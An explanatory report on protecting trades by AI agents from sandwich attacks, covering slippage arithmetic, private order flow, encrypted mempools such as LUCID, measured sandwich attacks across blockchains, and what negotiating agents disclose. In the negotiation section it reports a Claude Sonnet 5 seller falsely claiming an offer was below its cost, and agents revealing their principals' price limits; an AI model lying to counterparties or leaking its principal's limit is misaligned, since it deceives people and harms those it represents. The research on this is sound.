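Attacking costs something, if only the transaction fees. If it costs 1 A, the attacker is sure of coming out ahead only when the smallest possible trade is above 99.03 units. This threshold is roughly the cost divided by the tolerance, so it moves a long way when the tolerance changes:

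| Company's slippage tolerance | Smallest size that guarantees a profit, if an attack costs 1 A |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 196 |
| 0.1% | 916 |

A tolerance below about 0.49% would make the 200-unit trade unprofitable to attack. But ordinary price movements would then cancel the trade more often, and the company has to pay a supplier by Friday. The company could instead split the order into four trades of 50 units and space them out, but it would pay more in transaction fees and create a pattern that observers could find.

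An attacker who reads that a trade will be "up to 300 units" has no guaranteed gain, but one who reads "150 to 300 units" is guaranteed 0.52 A after costs. A compliance officer checking that a trade stays within policy mostly needs the upper figure, so a redacted plan can state a cap with little risk and leave out the floor. Attackers can still learn a floor in other ways. If everyone knows that the company never trades fewer than 120 units, attackers have a floor of 120 even when the plan hides the size completely.

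### Why hiding the direction matters more

An attacker who sandwiches thousands of trades can do without certainty. Suppose the attacker knows that the company is about to buy B and knows its tolerance, but not the size of the trade. The largest front-run that is safe for any trade, however small, is 50.38 A. If the company's trade is 200 units, the attacker earns 2.02 A. Knowing the exact size would have added only 0.02 A.

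The size of the trade hardly changes what the attacker should do. It mainly determines whether the profit covers the cost, which an attacker can judge from averages. If half of the company's trades are for 20 units and half for 200, an attacker who targets all of them loses 0.80 A on each small trade and makes 1.02 A on each large one after costs, for an average profit of 0.11 A per trade. Lin and colleagues likewise note that hiding the size perfectly removes the guaranteed profit but not necessarily the expected one.

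Hiding the direction, however, removes nearly all of the attacker's average gain in this example, because the attacker's first purchase can move the price only one way. If the attacker buys B for 50.38 A and the company then sells 200 B, the company gets a better price than it would have otherwise. The attacker has to sell after the price has dropped and loses 1.96 A. If the company is equally likely to buy or sell, the attacker gains 2.02 A half the time and loses 1.96 A the other half, for an average gain of 0.03 A before costs. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that no opening trade can worsen the price for both a buyer and a seller.

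The protection depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the direction of the trade. In this example, with a cost of 1 A, attacking becomes profitable on average once the attacker can guess the direction correctly about 74% of the time. Anyone who has noticed the company buying B every Friday, or who reads in its plan that it has to pay a supplier in B, can do that easily. Blacking out the amount but leaving in the goal therefore still reveals the direction.

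Hiding the trade also doesn't reduce the 3.92 B that the company loses by moving the price itself. If the price elsewhere hasn't changed, other traders can profit after the swap by bringing the pool's price back to match it, whether or not they knew about the swap in advance. To reduce that loss, the company needs a deeper pool, and announcing its plans may help it get one.

### When announcing a trade helps

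In 1991, the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer analysed "sunshine trading", in which traders announce the size of their orders in advance. Dealers lose money to traders who know more than they do, so they offer everyone worse prices to make up for it. A trader known to have no private information should therefore get a better price. An announcement also gives other people time to arrange the money to take the other side of the trade. In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, traders who announce typically pay less, while everyone else could end up better or worse off.

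Announcing could help the company in the same way if it led people to add tokens to the pool. If the pool held 20,000 units of each token instead of 10,000, the company's 200 A would buy 198.02 B, a gain of 1.94 B. But if the announcement also attracted a sandwich attack, the company would receive 196.04 B, slightly less than the 196.08 B it would have received from the smaller pool with no attack.

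Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) gives the case against announcing a trade. In their model, when large traders learn that someone has to sell, they sell too and buy back later at a lower price. The price falls further than it otherwise would, so the distressed seller gets less. The same can happen in reverse to a company that has to buy.

Either model can fit, depending on how others can respond. Admati and Pfleiderer's result requires enough people willing to take the other side, and enough notice for them to do it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's requires a trader who can't wait and rivals big enough to move the price. An order in the public mempool gives a few seconds' notice, which is enough for a bot that only has to trade first but too little for most people who might add tokens to the pool, though some bots specialise in doing so. An announcement made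 several days ahead that reveals no deadline or price limit is more likely to attract competition to take the other side.

Other traders also have to believe the announcement. A trader with inside information would write "pay a supplier" in its plan too, so the company might need an auditor to vouch for the payment. That would let the company show that the trade was innocent without publishing the invoice.

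### Alpha Arena: trading in public

Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, looks like a natural test of what happens when AI agents trade while their plans are public. In the first season, from October 18 to early November 2025, Claude and five other models traded on an exchange called Hyperliquid, each making a decision every two to three minutes. Visitors to Nof1's website could read each model's prompts and reasoning, including the prices at which it planned to sell. The models' wallet addresses were also public, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*, and viewers could copy the trades through an outside service.

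Four of the six models lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from $4,126 for GPT-5 to $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. But nobody appears to have published evidence that outsiders exploited the models' plans, and the losses have simpler explanations. Nof1 found in early runs that the models traded too often and that fees wiped out their small gains.

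The accounts were also hardly worth attacking. Claude's bitcoin position with the published exit plan was for 0.62 bitcoin, in a market with about 25,459 bitcoin in open contracts, worth roughly $2.7 billion. An attacker would have had to push the price of bitcoin down by about 1.5% to trigger Claude's stop-loss, the price at which it would automatically sell. Claude would then have lost about $1,000, and the attacker could have captured only part of that. The four losing models lost a total of $20,422 over the whole season, so even an attacker who took all of it would have earned less than many traders would risk on a single attempt to move the market.

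Hyperliquid's bitcoin market also differs from the pool in the company's example. In a small pool, an attacker can calculate the profit in advance and complete the attack in seconds. To exploit a published stop-loss in a deep market, an attacker has to spend heavily to move the price and hope that nobody pushes it back. Alpha Arena therefore provides very little evidence about the risk of publishing a pending swap.

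A later set of contests tested something closer to reading a rival's plan. In late 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares under four sets of rules, one of which let them see their rivals' account values and rankings, but not their plans. Grok 4.20 had its best result under that rule, as ThinkAdvisor reported, and made 158 trades there, compared with 1,418 by Qwen. Grok may have benefited from watching the others, but Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both rounds, points out that the contest can't show whether it traded less because of what it saw or because of market conditions.

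Developers of trading agents rarely test for exploitation, which makes the absence of evidence for it less meaningful. Simulated trading can't reveal exploitation, because simulated orders never reach the market and nobody can trade against them. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) analysed 2,627 positions, of which 2,144 were simulated, and states that the results "do not establish resistance to exploitation". Researchers could run a better test with Alpha Arena's records by checking whether prices reached the models' published stop-losses and then rebounded more often than they did at similar prices that no model had published.

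Larger groups of agents would make a more attractive target. The copying service allowed more money than Nof1's own to follow the same exit plan. If followers had put $20 million behind Claude's bitcoin trade, a forced sale would have been about 300 times larger. Agents can also make the same trade at nearly the same time without copying one another. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) ran 3,505 accounts, each with its own AI agent, that traded real cryptocurrency in Uniswap pools for three weeks in early 2026. Within an hour on March 1, agents for 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token, at a peak of 441 purchases a minute.

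None of the study's four main findings concerns outsiders trading against the agents. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, so under the constant-product rule a sandwich attack would have been profitable only against a purchase larger than about 2.3% of the pool. The fee probably protected most individual accounts. It would have given much less protection against someone who foresaw the rush, bought before it started and sold near the peak, because that person would have paid the fee only twice and gained from the combined effect of hundreds of purchases.

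## Hiding a trade until it executes, and where the protection fails

The company can keep its 200-unit swap out of the public mempool, but it must still tell someone about the swap to get it into a block. A wallet or trading app builds the transaction, a server passes it on, and a block producer gives it a place in the queue. Transactions that reach the block producer without going through the public mempool are called *private order flow*. The main ways to do this differ in who can read the trade before its place in the queue is final.

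### Who still sees the trade

The simplest choice on Ethereum is to send the swap privately to *builders*, firms that assemble blocks and bid to have theirs used. Builders and the operator of the server that forwards the transaction read it in plain text, so the company has to trust that they value its future business more than the profit from one sandwich. Finished blocks also pass through intermediaries before reaching the network, and US prosecutors have brought a case over an exploit of one of these intermediaries.

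A *rollup* is a faster blockchain that settles its accounts on Ethereum. It usually has a single *sequencer*, an operator that receives every transaction and decides the order. On Base and Arbitrum, two large rollups, outsiders cannot see the sequencer's queue. The company then has to trust only the sequencer instead of several block producers, but it has no other operator to use on that rollup if the sequencer misbehaves.

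An *order-flow auction* deliberately shows the trade to more people. After the company's purchase, the next trader can profit from a *back-run*, a trade that brings the pool's price back into line with other markets. If the tokens still trade one for one elsewhere, the back-runner pays 196.08 B into the pool, receives 200 A and makes 3.92 B before fees, which is what the company lost by moving the price. In the auction, traders called *searchers* bid for the right to make the back-run, and the company gets part of the winning bid. If it got half of the 3.92 B, it would recover as much as a sandwich attack would have cost it.

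The auction operator rejects bids that would front-run the company. But searchers need information to bid, and they might use it outside the auction. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes four such auctions on Ethereum. MEV-Share lets users choose which hints to give. MEVBlocker mixes real trades with decoys and removes the slippage tolerance. Blink and Merkle, which merged in 2026, show the full transaction, but only to searchers they have approved.

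A *hardware enclave* is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read. The company encrypts its trade to a key inside the enclave, where software can read the trade, discard it if it would fail and choose its place in the block. Searchers' programs can also run there and look for back-runs without showing the trade to the searchers. Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach point out in *On the limits of encrypted mempools* that users then have to trust the hardware.

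Encrypting a trade until the transaction order is final goes further, because even the block producer must place it without reading it, though someone still has to hold a decryption key.

| Route | Who can read the trade early | What the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Private submission | Wallet or app, forwarding server, builders | Their good behaviour |
| Single sequencer | Wallet or app, forwarding server, sequencer | One operator's good behaviour and sound software |
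| Order-flow auction | The same parties as in private submission, plus the auction operator and, in part or in full, the searchers | Limited hints, or the vetting of searchers |
| Hardware enclave | Wallet or app; anyone who can break into the enclave | The chip's design |
| Encryption until the order is final | Wallet or app, if it does the encrypting; whoever can decrypt | Key holders waiting until they should |

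### Threshold encryption

Anyone who held the whole decryption key could read every trade, so threshold encryption divides the key among a committee, and a set number of members must cooperate to decrypt anything. With a threshold of two, for example, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets a different point on the line. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, but any two members can draw the line and find the secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

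With a committee of 100 and a threshold of 67, an encrypted mempool could work like this:

1. The committee publishes an encryption key, and each member keeps a share of the matching decryption key.
2. The company encrypts its swap with the public key and broadcasts it.
3. A block producer puts the encrypted swap in a block, and the network makes the block final.
4. At least 67 members use their shares to produce partial decryptions, which anyone can combine to reveal the swap.
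5. The network executes the swap in the place it already holds.

In a simpler version, the committee publishes a whole key after each round. Garimidi and colleagues point out that this reveals every transaction encrypted with that key, including those left out of the block. A swap that just missed a block would be public while still waiting to execute. Decrypting only the included transactions avoids this but gives the committee more work, which newer schemes reduce by decrypting in batches.

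No threshold removes the need for trust. If decryption requires 67 of 100 members, any 67 can meet privately and read the trade early, and any 34 can prevent its decryption by not taking part. Raising the threshold to 90 makes secret reading harder, but 11 absent members can then block the trade. Early reading is also hard to punish, because a committee that decrypts a trade in private leaves no public evidence, whereas everyone can see when *validators*, the participants who propose and vote on blocks, try to rewrite the blockchain. Garimidi and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that validators who are honest about the order of blocks will be equally honest about secrets.

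### LUCID: commit before revealing

LUCID is a draft design for an encrypted mempool built into Ethereum. According to *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026), no known encryption scheme meets all of Ethereum's needs, which include messages of a practical size and a credible path to resisting quantum computers. LUCID therefore leaves the choice open. The sender can keep the key or encrypt the trade for a "key publisher", which could be a single firm or a threshold committee. In either case, the network must commit to a transaction's place before anyone reveals its contents.

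For the company's swap, the steps are:

1. The company encrypts the swap and attaches a public ticket, which covers the fees, identifies the key publisher and contains hashes (digital fingerprints) of the key and the hidden swap. The company cannot substitute a different swap later, because the fingerprints would not match.
2. It broadcasts the sealed swap. Some validators can put it on a list of transactions that the next block has to include.
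3. A builder bidding for the next block commits to a set of sealed transactions in a fixed order. The validator proposing the block publishes the winning bid.
4. Once the key publisher is confident that the network will keep this block, it releases the key.
5. A committee of validators votes on whether a valid key arrived in time.
6. The revealed swap executes at the top of the following block, before any ordinary transactions.

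Until the key is released, observers can see the ticket, the size of the encrypted message and when it arrived. The trader's identity can also stay hidden, because the account that signs the ticket need not be the one that makes the swap. But searchers can act on guesses. Garimidi and colleagues note that the amount of computation requested for a transaction can point to a particular exchange, and that some senders trade at regular intervals. If observers can link a Friday ticket to the company, they can guess that it is buying B, which gives an attacker most of the information needed.

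### The free option not to reveal

Committing before revealing gives attackers a new opening if senders can decline to reveal. Suppose an attacker seals a purchase of B for 50.38 A, pays for a place ahead of the company's swap, and waits for the company's key. If the company is buying B, the attacker releases its own key and sells the B afterwards in an ordinary transaction. If the company is selling B, the attacker withholds its key, and its purchase never happens.

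An attacker who doesn't know the trade's direction makes only 0.03 A on average if it can't withhold the key. Withholding the key when the company sells B avoids a 1.96 A loss and raises the average to 1.01 A before fees.

LUCID charges for the option through a "top-of-block fee", and whoever offers more goes first. A sender who reveals the key gets back all but 1/128 of the fee, while one who doesn't loses all of it. If the company offers 2 A, an attacker has to offer more to get ahead. Withholding the key would then cost the attacker slightly more than completing the losing trade, so the option is worth nothing. The attacker's average gain falls to about 0.01 A before other costs. The company pays 0.016 A if its key arrives on time, but loses the full 2 A if a network fault delays the key.

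The fee does little to protect a predictable trader. An attacker who guesses the trade's direction correctly nine times in ten makes about 1.6 A on average before fees, without withholding anything.

An attacker can also combine several options. Elowsson and colleagues calculate that someone who buys m places ahead of a sender can choose among as many as 2^(m−1) patterns of execution, or eight with four places. LUCID therefore lets senders limit how many sealed transactions may go before theirs. A strict limit is safer, but the swap may have to wait if others offer higher fees.

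The draft has no built-in penalty for a key publisher that fails to release a customer's key, so the customer bears the loss unless the publisher has agreed to cover it. One contributor to *Encrypt The Mempool!*, a forum thread of comments on LUCID and a rival design, suggests letting key providers post a deposit that they would lose if they failed to release a key.

### LUCID's status in December 2026

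Nobody can use LUCID on Ethereum yet. Its designers proposed it as a main feature of Hegotá, an upgrade now in preparation. In *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the team behind the rival EIP-8105 withdrew its own bid and backed LUCID. *h is for hardness* opposes including LUCID in Hegotá, objecting that the design is immature and leaks metadata, but is open to reconsidering it for a later upgrade. *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* agrees that good enough threshold encryption does not exist yet, but argues that LUCID's way around the problem has serious downsides.

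LUCID lost the contest and remains a draft with no place in a scheduled upgrade. It was not among the 62 proposals for Hegotá that the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) graded in September. In mid-November, it was also missing from the official lists of changes that developers had proposed, were considering or had declined, which Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2025) maintain in *EIP-8081*. Hegotá will include FOCIL, which gives users a way to get transactions into blocks without depending on builders but does not hide their trades.

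### Three years of sandwiches on protected trades

Traders therefore depend on the older protections, and Heimbach and colleagues measured how often those fail. They examined six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026: Ethereum, Base, Arbitrum, Solana, Monad and Tron. Solana and Monad send each transaction only to the next few block producers. Tron has a public mempool but is supposed to execute transactions in order of arrival. On Ethereum, they counted only victims whose transactions had never entered the public mempool.

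They had to infer the attacks from trading records. Their program looked for a bot that bought a token in a pool and then resold the same amount, to within 1%, with someone else's purchase in between. The resale had to come within five blocks or, on Solana, within two block producers' turns. A transaction could not count as both a victim and part of an attack.

Many fast traders buy and sell so often that some of their trades surround a stranger's by accident. To exclude them, the researchers kept only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches, made money before fees on at least 60% of them, and used sandwiches for at least a quarter of their swaps.

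| Blockchain | Protection | Sandwiches | Bots | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Only upcoming block producers receive the trade | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private submission, including auctions | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | Single sequencer | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | Single sequencer | 0 | 0 | – |
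| Monad | Only upcoming block producers receive the trade | 0 | 0 | – |

Attackers made over $346 million, more than 99% of it on Solana, where they made about $12 per sandwich. Arbitrum and Monad had no attacks, but the type of protection does not explain this, because Base and Solana have much the same protections. Monad had been running for only seven months. Heimbach and colleagues caution that the counts measure what attackers do today, not everything they could do.

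Private submission made attacks less precise. In Ethereum's public mempool, attackers usually trade immediately before and after the victim. Against private trades, a median of 58 transactions separated the attacker's purchase from the victim's, and a median of 131 separated the victim's purchase from the attacker's sale. Any other trade in the same liquidity pool in the meantime could spoil the attack. Even so, 91.9% of attacks on private trades were profitable before fees, compared with 98.9% of those in the public mempool.

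### How the trades leaked

On Solana, the early evidence points to validators. Until March 2024, the company Jito ran a service that held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds on their way to participating validators, and searchers could watch them. Half of the sandwiches in that period were in blocks produced by validators with well over their share of attacks. Jito closed the service, and three organisations later withdrew support from validators they linked to sandwiching. In the final period, which began in October 2025, validators with an outsized share accounted for only 2% of attacks.

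But attackers still made about 20,000 sandwiches a day, most now spanning several blocks. The victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. From the second quarter of 2025, users of one app, Axiom, made up at least 37% of victims each quarter, more than 13 times their share of trades. Counting only sandwiches with a single victim roughly halves that ratio. Heimbach and colleagues could not establish whether the apps leaked trades or their users bought more of the thinly traded tokens that attackers prefer.

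Since Jito's "don't front-run" flag became available, the Axiom app had set it on 98.5% of its users' sandwiched transactions. The flag prevents front-running only within Jito's own bundles of transactions, so users who saw "protected" on the screen were protected on only one of several routes. Only 16.5% of the sandwiches on flagged Axiom trades carried the payment associated with that route.

On Ethereum, no builder's blocks contained a clearly disproportionate share of the attacks, so the researchers turned to the auctions. They found 62.7% of victims' trades in the records of at least one. Some trades may have leaked because two auctions revealed different details about them. MEVBlocker shows searchers transaction hashes, with decoys mixed in. MEV-Share publishes a hash of each transaction's hash. A searcher who follows both can hash each MEVBlocker hash again and look for a match in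 MEV-Share. A match shows that the trade is not a decoy and lets the searcher combine the details from both auctions. Of the victims traced to an auction, 28.3% appeared in both MEVBlocker and MEV-Share.

Blink's records contained 62.2% of the victims traced to an auction. Its approved searchers saw those trades in full, so a single dishonest searcher could have exploited them, though the records do not prove that one did. Many of the victims also had little to gain from an auction. For 68.1% of all the Ethereum victims, only one active pool existed for the pair of tokens they traded, which rules out a direct back-run through a second pool.

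Private trades also leaked when Ethereum discarded a block that had arrived too late. By then the block's contents were public, but the trades in it still had to execute. The researchers found 56,730 private swaps in discarded blocks, and attackers later sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about 5%. These attacks are not part of the 30,607. The attackers' median profit was $37 when the trade had not reappeared in the public mempool and one cent when it had, because more attackers then competed.

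On Tron, attackers probably query many computers on the network for new trades, then try to get their own purchases to the block producer first. Tron states that its ordering rule stops about 98% of front-running and that most of the remaining attempts fail. The second claim looks wrong, since the bots in the study succeeded between 74% and 96% of the time. The 98% figure is harder to check, because a purchase that arrives after the victim's never forms a sandwich.

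The leaks on Base were small. One bot made 202 sandwiches over 16 days in August 2023, while a software fault was exposing pending transactions. In early 2025, another bot needed no access to pending trades. It exploited three wallets that ran a fixed loop more than 230 times, spending a similar amount on a different token roughly every two minutes. The bot bought and sold in neighbouring blocks, succeeded about half the time and made $206 before fees. It is a real counterpart to Ye and colleagues' simulated attacker, which predicted a regular trader's next move from its last 20 trades. An AI agent that makes large swaps on a schedule would be a more profitable target.

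### A study that found almost none

Gogol, Schneider and colleagues had reached a much more reassuring conclusion about rollups in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (January 2026). They searched Base, Arbitrum, Optimism, Unichain and ZKsync from January to September 2025 for traders who bought and sold in the same pool and block, with someone else's purchase in between. They found 54,527 such patterns, 93% of them on Base, then checked whether the patterns made economic sense as attacks.

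A real attacker should sell about as much as it bought, and should generally buy more when the victim's trade is larger. On Base, the trader's two swaps were within 10% of each other in only 14.3% of cases, and their size was only weakly related to the size of the supposed victim's trade. Over 95% of the patterns failed Gogol and colleagues' checks, and they conclude that most were false positives. The median result after costs was a loss on every rollup, from $0.44 on ZKsync to $2.23 on Base. They also estimate that an attacker who cannot see the sequencer's queue has a 5% to 20% chance of getting all three trades into one block in the right order.

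The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gogol and colleagues counted every suspicious pattern and showed that most were accidental, while Heimbach and colleagues first removed the bots whose patterns looked accidental and counted the rest. Gogol's team also searched only within single blocks. On Base, Heimbach's team found only 239 attacks between January and September 2025, all of them across blocks and all by the bot that exploited the fixed loop. Neither study found sustained attacks on Arbitrum.

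Both methods can miss attackers. A negative median can hide a few skilled attackers among thousands of accidental patterns, and a minimum of 100 sandwiches excludes anyone who attacks rarely. Still, the evidence suggests private sequencers have protected most rollup traders from sandwiches so far. The evidence on other abuses is much weaker. For example, neither study would have detected a wallet company that read its customers' orders and traded on them slowly or on a different exchange.

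### The case against hiding everything

Perfect encryption would stop sandwich attacks, but it would also stop auctions that pay users. Searchers cannot bid to back-run a trade in the same block if they learn nothing about it until its place is final. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of encrypted mempools, calls this a critical limitation of all current proposals. In the company's case, the 3.92 B would go to whoever reacted fastest after the reveal rather than to the company. Passerat-Palmbach works at Flashbots, which runs MEV-Share and so has an interest in preserving auctions, but users would still lose these payments.

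LUCID offers a partial remedy by letting a sender seal its own back-run directly behind its swap. The sender would have to design the back-run without knowing the exact prices at which it will execute. Elowsson and colleagues present their design as an alternative for people who do not want to depend on private intermediaries, and expect others to keep using those intermediaries.

Garimidi and colleagues doubt that trades would stay secret even if the encryption worked. Builders could pay users for their decryption keys, and users who don't know what their trades are worth would accept too little. Builders could also give the best places in a block to trades they can read. A wallet provider that encrypts on a user's behalf sees the trade first. Garimidi and colleagues think encryption may still suit large traders who can disguise their messages carefully and will pay more to avoid attacks.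 The company could be one of these traders.

### Counting everyone who handles the trade

Before choosing a route, the company should list everyone who can read the trade between the agent's decision and its execution. For a private swap on Ethereum, the list might include the firm that runs the agent, the wallet provider, the operator of the forwarding server and two builders. If each of the five has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given trade, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. An auction that adds 20 approved searchers, each with the same 1% chance, brings the list to 25 and raises the chance of a leak to 22.2%.

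The extra readers may still be worth having. If every leak leads to a full sandwich, the added risk costs the company an average of 0.34 B on the 200-unit swap. The auction covers this if it returns about 9% of the 3.92 B that a back-runner could earn. If the token trades in only one pool, there may be no back-run to sell, and the company would get nothing in return for the added risk.

The real probabilities are unknown, but the company can at least get its list of possible leaks right. It should check whether its app sends the same signed transaction through several services, as some apps do to improve the odds of inclusion or earn a rebate. It should count everyone who reads the agent's plan, because someone who sees the plan an hour early doesn't need to decrypt the trade. Anyone can read past trades on the blockchain, so the agent should also vary its timing and amounts. A tighter slippage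 tolerance limits the damage no matter who leaks the trade.

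## Deciding what a negotiating agent tells its counterparty

An agent that hides a trade from the market must still reveal it to the counterparty, but it can withhold its reservation price, the worst price it would accept.

Suppose the company's agent is buying a used server. The seller's cost is $600 and the company's ceiling is $1,000, so any price in between benefits both sides. A price of $800 splits the $400 total gain evenly. But a seller who knows the ceiling and can make a final offer will ask for $999, because the agent gains more by paying it than by walking away. Disclosing the ceiling can therefore cost the company up to $200 compared with an even split. The compliance officer can see the ceiling throughout, since checking the purchase doesn't require showing it to the seller.

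### What silence costs

Keeping quiet can lose the deal altogether. Suppose the seller knows only that the ceiling lies between $600 and $1,200, with every figure equally likely, and can make one final offer. If the seller asks for p, the expected profit is

(p − 600) × (1,200 − p) / 600

which is highest at $900. The company pays $900 and gains $100. A company with a ceiling of $850 would refuse, though, and the two sides would lose a deal worth $250 to them. On average, this seller loses half of the possible deals.

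The company with the $850 ceiling could save the deal by disclosing it, but the seller would then ask for $849, so the company would gain almost nothing. The seller also has little reason to believe the disclosure, because a company willing to pay $1,000 would want to claim the same ceiling.

In 1983, economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that better bargaining rules can't fully solve this problem. Their result applies when each side's value is private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both sides act in their own interests and are free to walk away, and no outsider pays a subsidy, no procedure can guarantee every trade that would benefit both.

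Disclosing a limit can also make a bargainer stronger. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that weakness in bargaining is often strength. Suppose the company locks its agent's wallet at $700 and lets the seller verify the lock. The seller can then take $700 or nothing. It accepts because $700 is $100 above cost, and the company gains $300 instead of $200.

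This works only if the limit is binding. A seller who suspects that the company will raise the cap later, or send a second agent with a higher one, will wait. The cap also has to be above the seller's cost, which the company doesn't know. If the cost were $750, the cap would prevent a deal worth $250.

### Ten models, three markets

Language models don't always respond to disclosure as ideal bargainers should in theory. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran the same markets with ten models at three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the coarse level, it also had approximate information about the other agents, and at the full level it knew their exact values. In the main tests, all the agents in a market were copies of one model, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

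The coarse information depended on the market. In resource trading, two agents swapped units of two goods, and each learned which good the other valued more. In a double auction, three buyers and three sellers learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, then all named their prices simultaneously. In bargaining over a single item, such as the server, the agents learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed.

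| Market and model | Share of the maximum total gain, coarse information | Share of the maximum total gain, full information |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Double auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Resource trading, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trading, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource trading, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

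Full information made nine of the ten models do worse in the auction. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The pairing still allowed over 99% of the possible gains, but agents that knew the others' limits tried to capture a larger share. If a buyer who has learned of the $600 cost bids $650, and a seller who has learned of the $1,000 ceiling asks $950, they miss a trade that both wanted and cannot try again.

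In resource trading, the effect of exact values depended on the model. With them, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain while shrinking the total. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to do this, such offers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. That agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, and the other's fell by 22.5. Exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna find some of the good trades they had missed with coarse information. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, full information helped nine of the ten models. Detail seems to help when a good deal is hard to find, and to do harm when one is easy to find and the agents fight over how to share it.

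In bargaining over one item, the total gain is fixed, so the score measures how evenly the agents split it. If one side gets a fraction s of the gain, the score is 4 × s × (1 − s), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one side takes everything. With a limit of four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but cut the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. For the server, where the total gain is $400, a score of 0.84 means gains of $120 and $280, and a score of 0.24 means gains of $26 and $374. If every deal had those splits, and failed negotiations counted as zero, disclosure would raise the pair's average combined gain from $280 to $373 and cut the weaker side's average gain from $84 to $24.

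The weaker side was usually the one that could not make the last offer. With only two messages, the first agent names a price and the second can only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 68.8% of the gain under coarse information and 97.3% under full information. For the server, those shares correspond to prices of $875 and $989. When the seller could only respond, it got 0.4% under full information. Longer talks helped, and with six messages seven of the ten models scored better overall with full information than with coarse. Grok 4.7 was an exception, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they went first.

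The effect of full information also depended on the size of the gap between cost and ceiling. In tests that paired four of the models with one another, all six pairings scored better with full information when the gap was small, presumably because the agents had little to bargain over and mainly needed to find a price that worked. When the gap was large, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored worse with it. These markets were small and artificial, with only 15 pairs of costs and ceilings in the bargaining tests, and the models ran at low reasoning effort. A company could reasonably use the general pattern as a guide, but not the specific percentages.

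### Coarse signals and mediators

To get the "a deal is possible" signal outside an experiment, the company could give its ceiling and the seller its cost to a verifier, which would report only whether the ceiling is above the cost. The verifier could be a trusted firm or a cryptographic protocol that compares the figures without revealing them. It should answer only once, because a seller allowed to keep submitting new costs could halve the range of possible ceilings with each answer. Ten answers would narrow a range of $600 to $1,200 down to less than a dollar.

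An agent's own word is a poor substitute for a verifier. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which would have paid up to 26.6, raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected that too, and neither side gained anything.

Confirming that a deal is possible keeps both sides talking, but it doesn't protect the price. A seller making one final offer would ask for $900 with or without that confirmation, because no sale can happen unless the buyer's ceiling is above the seller's cost.

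A slightly more informative signal can do better. Suppose the verifier will certify that a company's ceiling is below $900, but only if it is. A seller who sees the certificate expects a ceiling between $600 and $900, so the most profitable price is now $750. The company with the $850 ceiling buys the server and gains $100. A company without a certificate must have a ceiling above $900. The seller's best price for it is still $900, so it pays the same as before. Deals now happen 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the seller's average profit rises from $150 to $187.50.

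The certificate works because it gives only an upper limit, like a published cap on the size of the token swap. Certifying that the ceiling is at least $950 would only raise the price. Narrowing the band also brings the company closer to full disclosure, until the seller can ask for almost the exact ceiling.

A mediator can use exact figures without passing them on. Erdogan and colleagues used a third copy of the model as the mediator, which proposed a resource trade to maximise the total gain. Each agent then privately accepted or rejected it. Across four models, a mediator with exact values came close to the maximum. With less information, the mediator did worse than agents negotiating directly, who could learn from each other's replies. A mediator therefore needs the figures that the parties want to keep secret, which adds another place they can leak from. It is also less useful for a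 purchase like the server, where the total gain is the same at any price.

### How often agents reveal the limit

Even if a company decides to keep its ceiling secret, its agent may still disclose it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents disclose such limits using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated consumer disputes and sales involving refunds, medical bills, second-hand goods and the like. Each agent received its principal's limit and negotiated with a scripted counterparty for up to ten turns. Across 1,435 test scenarios, 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal that broke it.

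In one of these negotiations, a Gemma model was bargaining for a credit for an internet customer. It wrote that its client would settle for $165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145", and the deal closed at $145.

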